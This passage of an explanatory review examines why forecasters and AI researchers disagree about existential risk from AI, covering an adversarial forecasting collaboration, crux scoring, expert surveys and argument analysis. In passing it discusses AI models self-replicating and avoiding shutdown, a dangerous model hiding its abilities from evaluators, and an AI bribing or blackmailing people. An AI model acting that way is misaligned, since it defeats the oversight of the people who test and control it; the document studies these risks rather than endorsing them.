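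Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. One raised their estimate after discussing instrumental convergence and learning that somebody else was more worried than expected, then lowered it because regulation seemed likely to slow AI development. Another answered the questions from Carlsmith's report and got about a hundredth of the figure they had been giving. They said they had "been hedging up" and cut their estimate from 0.2% to 0.1%. One skeptic doubled their forecast because most people's were higher, citing the wisdom of crowds, but their earlier cuts had been larger, and they finished at 0.02%, down from 0.1%.

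Adversarial collaborations in other fields don't usually end with one side adopting the other's view either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them and found that about 34% reported some updating of beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could run experiments together, though. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, report a dispute in which the two camps moved closer after seeing the results of joint tests. The participants in the AI risk collaboration had no such results, so they could only ask what they would believe if certain things happened later.

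### Whether they misunderstood each other

Some readers of the tournament results had suspected that the two sides had never properly engaged with each other's arguments. The 2023 project was partly a test of this.

Afterward, the organizers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The skeptics said that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for worry was mostly theoretical. When the concerned participants summarized the skeptics' case, they gave much the same list. The skeptics could likewise give the concerned group's arguments, which were that alignment is an unsolved problem, that competition makes companies careless, and that AI had improved faster than many people predicted. They added that society should prepare for terrible outcomes even if they are unlikely, an argument that the concerned group rarely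 used and that people need less if they think the chance is 25%.

In their summary, Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against misunderstanding, but in their conclusion they call it "strong." "Moderate" seems fairer, because the researchers themselves compared the lists and didn't ask participants whether the other side had understood them. Some participants complained that it hadn't. Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the skeptics as a group, and one skeptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group.

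Still, the participants could state each other's case so well that ignorance of the arguments can't explain much of the 200-fold difference in their odds. They may also have looked for confirmation of their own views, as Karger and colleagues suspected people did in the tournament, because someone can summarize an argument accurately and still look harder for its faults than for those in her own.

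### How to score a crux

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. Participants spent about 10 minutes each on 33 of the most promising, and about an hour each on four questions that the organizers had defined more carefully. For each one, they gave the chance that the event would happen and their credence in catastrophe if it did. Those two figures and their current credence determine what their credence should be if the event doesn't happen.

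Suppose a concerned participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of a certain event at 20%. If the event happens, her estimate of the chance of catastrophe will fall to 6.2%. Otherwise, it will rise to 29.7%.

To measure how much she expects to learn, Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the logarithm of the probability she assigned to whatever actually happened. If the event happens and she moves to 6.2%, she will expect to score better than if she had stayed at 25%. With natural logarithms, the expected improvement is:

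0.062 × ln(0.062/0.25) + 0.938 × ln(0.938/0.75) = 0.123

The same calculation for a move to 29.7% gives 0.006. She weights these by the chances of the two results:

0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.006 = 0.029

Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.562 on the same scale, so the crux is worth about 5% of complete knowledge. The share is this small because she thinks the answer that would cut her credence by three quarters is unlikely, and the more likely answer would hardly change her mind.

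This example is about as good as the best question for the median concerned participant, which was worth 5.3% as much as complete knowledge. The median skeptic's best question was worth 9.5%. Both figures are based on each person's own best question, and no question with an answer due by 2030 did nearly as well across a whole group.

Questions about some alarming events score low because people think the events are so unlikely. The median skeptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two large disasters within three years, the second worse than the first. But they gave this only a 0.25% chance by 2030, so learning the answer was worth about 0.01% as much as complete knowledge.

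### Why nobody can expect to move in a known direction

The participant's two possible future credences average out to her present one:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

This has to be true of anyone whose credences are consistent. If she expected her future credence to average 20%, she would already have reason to say 20% today. She can still expect to change her mind, and can even think her credence is more likely to rise than to fall, as long as the possible fall is large enough to keep the average at today's figure.

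One skeptic discovered this rule during the project. They had put the risk at one in 100 million, and remarked on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change that figure, almost certainly upward. They then concluded that the figure must be too low and multiplied it by 10. Later they multiplied it by 10 again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

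The rule also limits what a skeptic can say would change their mind. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of ever raising their estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. So when the concerned side asked skeptics to name a likely event that would worry them a great deal, no consistent skeptic could name one.

### Why the best shared crux would close so little of the gap

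If two people agree about what an event would mean for the risk but disagree about how likely the event is, each will expect the other's estimate to move toward their own. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine that Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Alice thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will cause explosive economic growth by 2030, and Bob thinks there is a 44% chance. Both would put the risk at 90% if the growth happened and below 1% if it didn't, so by 2030 they would agree almost completely.

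The participants' best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. This was the most useful crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant.

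Rosenberg and colleagues work through the example of the pair with the median result, a concerned participant they gave the alias Yael and a skeptic they gave the alias Blake.

| | Yael | Blake | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in catastrophe now | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 |
| Chance that METR finds the abilities | 31.5% | 15% | |
| Credence if it does | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 |
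| Credence if it doesn't | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 |

The expected gap is still 22.7 points under Yael's probability that METR will find the abilities, because she can't expect her estimate to rise or fall on average, and Blake's would barely change whatever METR found. Under Blake's probability, Yael's estimate would fall to about 21% on average, leaving a gap of 20.9 points. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two probabilities by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives a 22% chance that METR finds the abilities.

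With that figure, the expected gap is 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48 because they calculate that disagreement falls by 5.35% on a logarithmic scale, then reduce the 22.7-point gap by that percentage. By either method, the crux removes about a twentieth of the disagreement.

The answer also would not bring Yael and Blake to an estimate midway between theirs. If METR finds nothing, Yael becomes a little less worried and Blake's estimate doesn't change. If METR does find the abilities, both become more worried, but Yael's estimate rises so much more than Blake's that they end up further apart in percentage points.

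Other skeptics would respond more strongly than Blake. The median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if METR found the abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance. The concerned participants gave it a median chance of 25% and disagreed about what it would mean. Xander would rise from 35% to 45%, because dangerous AI would be closer than expected. Ume would fall from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a dangerous system clever enough to pass would probably hide its abilities or use them, so one that openly demonstrated them would almost certainly be well aligned.

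The wording also leaves some room for argument. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong pointed out that for models built to run on specialized servers, one task would be far harder than the rest and would need a team of human engineers.

### The two groups' different cruxes

The table shows median answers for some of the best cruxes and for one that looked promising but made no difference. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row don't have to average to the group's overall credence.

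| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a theoretical solution | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
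| The median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| AI sways a democratic election on its own initiative | 2% | 20% / 21% | 0.3% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| The US government requires tests of AI systems before release | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

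The groups had very different expectations for 2030. The concerned participants gave an 80% chance that the US would require testing, and the skeptics gave 10%. Yudkowsky and Christiano, by contrast, struggled to find any near-term forecast to bet on. But many of the groups' differences were unrelated to their disagreement about catastrophe. Neither group's median estimate of the risk would change if the tests became law. Faster US economic growth made no difference either, and participants explained that 4% a year wouldn't be very surprising and had no clear connection to the risk.

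Alignment questions mattered to the concerned group, while questions about deadly technology and visible AI misbehavior mattered to the skeptics, so answering one group's questions would do little to persuade the other.

Events before 2030 might still bring the groups together. Participants considered each crux separately, and nobody asked them what they would think if several surprising things happened at once. Better questions may also exist, and Rosenberg and colleagues invited readers to suggest some.

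### Peers' opinions as a crux

Among the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned participants' question was about the alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, and the skeptics' was about the superforecasters from the 2022 tournament.

This may reflect a shared way of thinking rather than tribal loyalty. If superforecasters who now put the risk at 0.4% were to put it at 5% in 2030, something must have persuaded them, and it would probably persuade other people who think as they do. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this explanation more likely than simple deference to one's friends, though they couldn't separate the two.

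The two groups gave different weight to each other's authorities. The median concerned participant would update somewhat if superforecasters changed their minds, though less than if alignment researchers did. But seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said their own estimate wouldn't move if those researchers changed their minds. Gus explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so if they couldn't convince him now, he wasn't sure he should follow them later.

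This largely explains why the skeptics moved so little. If learning that Christiano had halved his estimate wouldn't matter to them, his current estimate can't matter much either. They had spent 80 hours learning what worried experts believed and why, but they didn't treat the experts' belief itself as evidence. This explanation is tentative because these were 10-minute forecasts, and a skeptic at 0.1% may not have bothered to write down a change to 0.09%.

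The question about alignment researchers would probably also drive the groups further apart. Riley, who is concerned, has an estimate of 30%, which would fall to 15% if the researchers halved theirs and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic whose estimate is one in a billion, wouldn't change it in either case. Both think the researchers probably won't change their minds, so the gap would most likely grow from 30 points to about 34.

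### Disagreement about the longer term

Near the end of the project, one participant suggested a survey about a wider range of futures. The survey revealed more agreement than anything else in the project had.

The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that "powerful AI", which outperforms people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, would exist by 2100. The median concerned participant gave 88%. So the skeptics' low estimates of AI risk didn't come from a belief that AI would stall.

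The skeptics expected AI to take far longer to displace humans as the main force that determines the future. In the survey, this meant AI having at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer for when this would happen was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics said it would never happen.

The skeptics gave several reasons for expecting more than three centuries to pass after AI had overtaken people in most fields. A long tail of important tasks might still need humans, as had happened with self-driving cars. Robots might lag far behind software, and without them an AI would find it hard to control physical resources. People might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The skeptics gave this possibility a 20% chance, and the concerned group gave it 4%. The concerned group answered that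 an AI could hire, bribe or blackmail people to act for it, and that once AI reached human level it would speed up its own development.

The survey also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI or its misuse, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in the typical country's average life rating to below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Concerned | Skeptics |
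|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group put the chance of a bad outcome over 1,000 years at 40%, and the skeptics put it at 30%. Their odds differ by a factor of about 1.6, compared with 208 for existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that the groups disagree mainly about timing and the most extreme outcomes.

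The more detailed answers partly support this. For outcomes before 2100 that humanity would survive, such as mass death or widespread misery, the concerned group's medians add up to 8% and the skeptics' to 7.5%. For extinction, they add up to 15.5% and about 0.06%. Adding medians is a rough method, but the difference on extinction is too large for that to explain.

However, the agreement over 1,000 years is less solid than the disagreement over the next 77. The skeptics' 30% includes events eight or nine centuries away, yet they doubted that anyone could forecast a few decades ahead. Two people can also agree on a total probability while one is thinking of extinction in the 2040s and the other of a surveillance state in the 2600s.

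The groups also disagreed about what a powerful AI would want. Blake, the skeptic, pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes, but nobody tries to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Other skeptics thought an AI could usually get what it wanted more easily without deception or violence. Teshi, on the concerned side, replied that an AI could harm people without any desire to kill them. Humans have reshaped most of the planet's surface for their own purposes without consulting other mammals, and a much more capable AI could do the same to us.

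The difficulty of killing the last survivors explains only part of the gap. When the organizers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%, still a 47-fold difference in odds.

### Worldviews

The participants kept returning to disagreements that weren't specifically about AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. The skeptics thought it extraordinary to claim that a species which had survived for hundreds of thousands of years would die out within a lifetime, while the concerned participants thought it extraordinary to claim that people would live safely alongside something much cleverer than themselves.

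The skeptics generally expected the world to change slowly, because new technologies take time to build, sell and get used to, and old ones stay in use longer than people predict. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. They thought past rates of change were a poor guide to a technology that might be as unusual as the human species.

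The groups also differed over how far to trust a long argument. Blake said that theories usually fail when they meet reality, unless they rest on something like mathematics. He compared stories about AI disaster to fears about the Y2K bug. Gus had come to distrust thought experiments after spending time on them at college. The concerned participants knew that such arguments often fail, but thought they had little else to go on because the situation was unprecedented.

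Teshi noticed that skeptics multiplied the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, and got a low risk, while concerned participants multiplied the probabilities of the things that must go right for humanity to survive, and got a high one. Soares had made the same point about Carlsmith's six premises two years earlier. Here, though, each side had chosen its own format, so the format reflected the disagreement more than it caused it.

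Worldview best describes the disagreement that remained after eight weeks, but it doesn't yet explain much. Rosenberg and colleagues inferred it from the participants' comments, and didn't test whether the same skeptics distrust long arguments about other subjects or whether the concerned participants trust them. They don't claim to know what causes the difference, but mention professional training, personality and social incentives as possibilities. Training is an obvious candidate. Superforecasters often do well on their usual questions by assuming that things will go on much as before, while AI safety researchers spend their careers thinking about systems that don't exist yet.

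Facts can also change people's worldviews. One concerned participant lowered an estimate by about a quarter after learning that other human species had fared better than expected, which revised one of the comparisons on which the concerned view rests. Few people in the project seem to have looked for such evidence, perhaps because the organizers had asked them to look for events that would happen by 2030.

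### How much weight the study can bear

With 11 people in each group, some of the results depend on who happened to take part. Rosenberg and colleagues checked this by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 at random from the originals. The concerned group's top cruxes were fairly stable across the draws. The order of the skeptics' cruxes was mostly noise, except that the question about superforecasters ranked above each of the others in about three quarters of the draws.

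The size of the gap does not show how much experts in general disagree, because the organizers deliberately chose people with views far apart. They also chose skeptics who had spent four months in the tournament without becoming worried, and such people were unlikely to change their minds in another two months.

Recruitment through Open Philanthropy's network is a more serious problem. The organization's staff recommended concerned participants and reading for the skeptics, and a panel of its researchers would have decided whether AI was to blame for a catastrophe. This gave the skeptics access to well-informed opponents, which the tournament had lacked. But it also means the concerned participants probably shared many assumptions and had learned about the risk from the same people. The skeptical side had only two domain experts, so the study can't separate being worried from being a specialist,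 and it provides little evidence about skeptics such as LeCun, who know the technology as well as anyone.

The conditional forecasts were also shaky. After 10 minutes on the question about two escalating AI disasters, the median concerned participant said the disasters would raise the risk to 37%. After an hour on the same question, the median was 17%, lower than their median estimate before any disaster. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of how governments and the public were responding. People may not be good at predicting what will change their minds, in which case the METR question could matter much more or much less than 5%.

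In a comment on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), the team's own summary, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to the definition of catastrophe and called the focus on extinction "confusing and possibly misleading". He wrote that his views were otherwise similar to the concerned group's, but that he thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. Someone who shared that ratio and put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% would put extinction at 5%, and would have looked like a moderate in this study. Under Carlsmith's definition, by contrast, a permanent loss of human control could count as a catastrophe even if everyone survived.

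Greenblatt was also unsure what it would mean for AI to displace humans as the main force in the world. He asked whether it would count if people followed the advice of AI systems that truly served their interests, or gradually turned themselves into artificial minds. Some of the 405-year gap between the two groups' answers may come from different readings of what counts as displacement.

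## What surveys show about questions, knowledge and selection

A sample of twenty-two people is too small to show how common a misunderstanding is among the thousands who work on AI. Surveys reach many more people, though often for only 15 minutes each. They can help test whether experts are answering different questions, whether they know the same arguments, and whether their views depend on who enters a field and what they stand to gain.

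### How wording changes the answers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round is the latest with full results, since the group's *FAQ* still described the 2024 results as "coming soon" in October 2025. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers that 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues gave in October 2023. Those answers are a poor guide to what researchers think now, but they are a good test of how wording affects answers, because the organizers gave different versions of the same question to randomly chosen groups.

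Each respondent answered one of the first three questions in the table, and nearly everyone answered the last.

| What the question asked about | Median | Share who said at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing the same outcome within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
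| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, assuming that machines come to outperform people at every task | 5% | 38% |

Losing control of AI is one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so the second question should have received lower answers than the first. Its answers were higher, perhaps because naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. But the doubled median exaggerates the difference. Many people answer in round numbers, and the share who said at least 10% was just under half for the first question and just over half for the second, which is enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. With groups of this size, the difference of four percentage points between those shares could even be chance.

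Wording had a much larger effect on dates. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The format of the question also mattered. For machines that could do every task, people asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50% gave a date 17 years away, while the probabilities that others gave for fixed years implied a date 34 years away.

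Similar questions can also make opinion seem to have changed more than it has. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. In 2023, only 35% of the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may well have shifted, but the 2023 question was about optimism and did not offer stopping as an answer. An organization can even change the question when it reports the results, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with an expert panel in 2025 before correcting its wording.

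Still, people who read the same wording differed from one another much more than the randomly chosen groups did. Changing the wording roughly doubled the median odds at most, while individual answers to a single version ranged from almost zero to near certainty. On the first question in the table, the median was 5% and the mean was 16%, because some people gave very high figures.

### Dietterich's criticism

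Some researchers think the questions encourage worry. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said many took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that required assuming machines would one day outperform humans at everything, which some AI researchers doubt. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it, because it included questions about extinction without an explanation of how AI would cause it.

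Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that the public should know whether most AI researchers consider extinction a real concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. The results also weaken part of the criticism, since only the last question in the table includes the assumption Dietterich disliked, and it had the smallest share of high answers. The question that came closest to naming a mechanism had the largest share, so the kind of detail van Erven wanted might not have made respondents less worried. There is also little sign that respondents quit in protest, since 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, according to AI Impacts.

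Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were carefully analyzing the risk, and this objection is harder to answer. AI Impacts asked people how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Those who said "a little" or "very little" gave extinction or disempowerment a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. AI Impacts reasonably takes this as proof that a worried minority did not produce the result. But it also suggests that 5% is simply what many people say about a disaster they consider unlikely and can't rule out.

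People may also write 5% when they mean something tiny, as the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment with a list of rare events suggested. Grace replies that someone who means one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1%, though she accepts that many of those answers may stand for tiny fractions of a percent. This hardly affects the median, but it makes the size of the gap between a typical respondent and the most skeptical ones very uncertain.

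### Evidence and ignorance in one number

People who have the same event in mind may still be answering different questions about it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability mixes what people know with what they don't.

He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. If someone asks how strongly the evidence supports a star coming up, you might say 1/6, because only one side certainly has a star. If they ask whether a star could come up, you might say 4/6, because only two sides certainly lack one. If they ask for the probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star and the others may be similar.

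Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief and the 4/6 Plausibility, terms from a branch of mathematics called Dempster-Shafer theory. He divides a person's state of knowledge into certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I), which add up to 1. For the die, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6. The probability leaves out the ignorance:

p = C / (C + N) = (1/6) / (3/6) = 1/3

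Two experts who know very different amounts can therefore give the same probability of catastrophe. Suppose one has C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and I = 0. She understands everything that affects the outcome except chance, and she says 25%. The other has C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996. He knows almost nothing, but a quarter of the little he knows points to catastrophe, so he also says 25%. The Plausibility of catastrophe is 25% for her and 99.7% for him. A government would have much more reason to pay for research if all its experts were like him.

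Some of the disagreement about AI could come from people who state their Belief when someone asks for a probability. In Lohn's formula, the probability is the Belief multiplied by 1/(1 − I). That factor is 2 for the die, which is half unknown, 10 for a person who is 90% ignorant, and 100 for one who is 99% ignorant. The expert who knows almost nothing has a Belief of 0.1% and a probability of 25%. Two people with the same evidence as that expert could therefore agree and still give the two medians with which the 2023 collaboration began, if one stated the Belief and the other the probability.

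This probably did not happen in the collaboration. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, and someone who assigned 0.1% to events that happened a quarter of the time would not have built such a good record. Confusion between Belief and probability is more likely in interviews and social media posts, where people often give a P(doom) without saying what they mean by it.

Lohn also describes a case in which two groups have the same Belief and truly disagree.

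| | C | N | I | Probability by Lohn's formula | Probability if each splits the unknown part evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 25% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 50% |

The groups see equally little direct evidence of catastrophe. The skeptics think they have plenty of evidence against it, while the concerned group thinks hardly anyone knows anything. Lohn's formula treats what people don't know as if it will resemble what they do know, which makes the groups' odds differ by a factor of 333. If each group instead treated the unknown part as equally likely to go either way, as in the last column, their odds would differ by a factor of only three. The evidence alone can't settle which assumption to make, so the groups disagree about priors. This disagreement could account for a 100-fold gap, and clearer vocabulary wouldn't resolve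 it.

How others should combine experts' estimates also depends on what the experts mean by the rest of their 100%. Suppose two experts with independent evidence are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest is ignorance, neither has any evidence against catastrophe, and their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If the rest is certainty that catastrophe won't happen, one standard rule gives about 4%.

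AI experts mostly share their evidence, and Lohn suggests a method closer to averaging for such cases. If nobody is ignorant of anything, the method gives the geometric mean of the odds. He admits that the various rules can give strange results, and that people may be no better at judging their Belief than their probability. He proposes asking experts to rate the strength of the evidence for catastrophe and, separately, the evidence against it, as well as to give a probability. Until somebody does this with a large group of AI experts, we can't tell how much of their disagreement comes from the way they handle ignorance.

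### Whether skeptics know the arguments

If many experts have never heard the main arguments for worry, hearing them might remove some of the disagreement. Severin Field tested experts' knowledge in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The list also included about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge that funded the survey. About a tenth (111 people) replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, and at most about ten were safety researchers.

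Respondents rated their knowledge of several terms, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". For instrumental convergence, the idea behind Carlsmith's argument, 21% said they knew it well or fairly well, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and the rest knew a little. Field mistakenly reports that only 21% had heard of it. More respondents, 47%, said they knew the alignment problem well or fairly well.

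Field's survey partly measured vocabulary, because respondents could know an idea without knowing the term for it. Most could not have explained instrumental convergence, but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

Respondents' opinions formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected it to try to preserve itself and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Many people hold some opinions from each cluster. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% said that people generally overstated those risks.

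People who knew more about AI safety were somewhat more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the others. But most of the links between knowledge and worry were weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The few safety researchers surveyed could have produced much of that correlation, since they knew the terms and were far more worried than everyone else.

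Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. The correlation between familiarity and worry can't establish this. Learning about instrumental convergence might make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about it. People may also pick up both the vocabulary and the worry from colleagues, without either causing the other.

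The same survey included an experiment on this point, in which each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was one of Carlsmith's reviewers. The fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. The texts barely changed anyone's opinions, and Field could not distinguish their effects from chance. Only 87 people remained by that stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Five minutes of reading is also a weak substitute for real study, but the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration studied the subject for weeks and hardly changed their views either.

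In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, by contrast, 55% of AI researchers said that people's concerns about future risks came from misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Field also found some support for this view, because the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about standard machine learning. Each side can therefore point to gaps in the other's knowledge, as participants in the 2022 tournament did.

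### A talk at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, whose estimate was the highest among Carlsmith's reviewers, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience also asked questions. Kestin and Soares asked the audience for their estimates before and after the event (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 completed both surveys.

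Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, a move of only one range among the seven they could choose from. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Those who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their estimates the most.

| Knowledge before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change in percentage points |
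|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This pattern would appear if the audience were stubborn, or if it were reasonable but already knew the arguments and so learned nothing from hearing them again. The experts' downward shift is weak evidence because it comes from only two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have learned more from the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models understand human goals better because they learn from human writing.

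The event had no comparison group, and the speaker was one of the researchers. People who have just heard a warning may also feel some pressure to sound more worried, even in an anonymous poll. It would be useful to know whether an equally good speaker arguing the other side could have lowered the newcomers' answers by as much.

Before the talk, knowledge and worry were not clearly related in this audience, unlike in Field's sample. That may be because people who knew little about AI risk but chose to attend were already unusually worried. In a broader group, unequal knowledge could explain some of the disagreement between newcomers and specialists, but much less of the disagreement among specialists.

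### Where the arguments diverge

People who know each other's arguments and still disagree must reject some part of them. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for those parts in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, recorded between 2018 and March 2026. They used several AI language models to break down what guests had said about AI into conclusions and the claims supporting them. This gave 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They then used the models to compare each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, to find the basic disagreements that gave rise to the others.

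| Type of claim | Share of basic disagreements | Share expected from how often guests made such claims |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| What is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| What words mean | About 4% | About 5.5% |

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable. LeCun thinks AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and that good AI systems can counter bad ones, as spam filters block unwanted email. Yampolskiy thinks AI will keep modifying itself and that nobody gets a second chance after a fatal mistake. They disagree about what would happen if a dangerous system appeared, and showing them more facts about today's AI might not resolve this.

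Few of the disagreements were about definitions, which counts against the idea that experts are mostly talking past each other. However, the method compares arguments, not percentages, so it would miss a disagreement between two guests who made similar arguments but had different deadlines in mind. The low share for values is also uncertain, because guests often left their values unstated and the models had to infer them. Still, the method can find disputes about values. Values and definitions made up a larger share of the disagreements about AI companions than of those about extinction, though the sample on companions was small.

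Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. Their check covered how well the models extracted the arguments, not how well the disagreements were sorted by type. The podcast's guests are mostly prominent people chosen by one host. Many of the guests Koçak and colleagues paired had never debated each other, and some might have dropped an objection if they had heard the reply. But the two sides in the 2023 collaboration did hear the replies, and they also ended up disagreeing mostly about how the world works.

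### Who enters a field and who answers

Experts on AI risk may be more worried than other people because they know more, or because worried people are more likely to become experts. Suppose 1,000 students hear the same lecture on the subject. Afterward, 600 put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, 300 at 10% and 100 at 40%. If 1% of the least worried students go into AI safety, along with 10% of the middle group and half of the most worried, the field gains 86 people. Their median estimate is 40%, while the median for the whole class is 2%, although nobody has learned anything since the lecture. The same process could make people who build AI products less worried than average.

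Differences between groups fit this account. The Harvard audience's median estimate before the talk was 50%, while AI researchers' median on a similar question in 2023 was 5%. However, the Harvard audience also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. According to Epoch AI, three quarters of participants in a survey on AI progress in 2025 gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 38% in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The first group had volunteered to forecast AI, while AI Impacts wrote to every author it could find. In the 2022 tournament, 15 specialists in existential risk gave a median probability of 4.75% to extinction from AI, and AI experts gave 3%, though the margins of error overlap widely.

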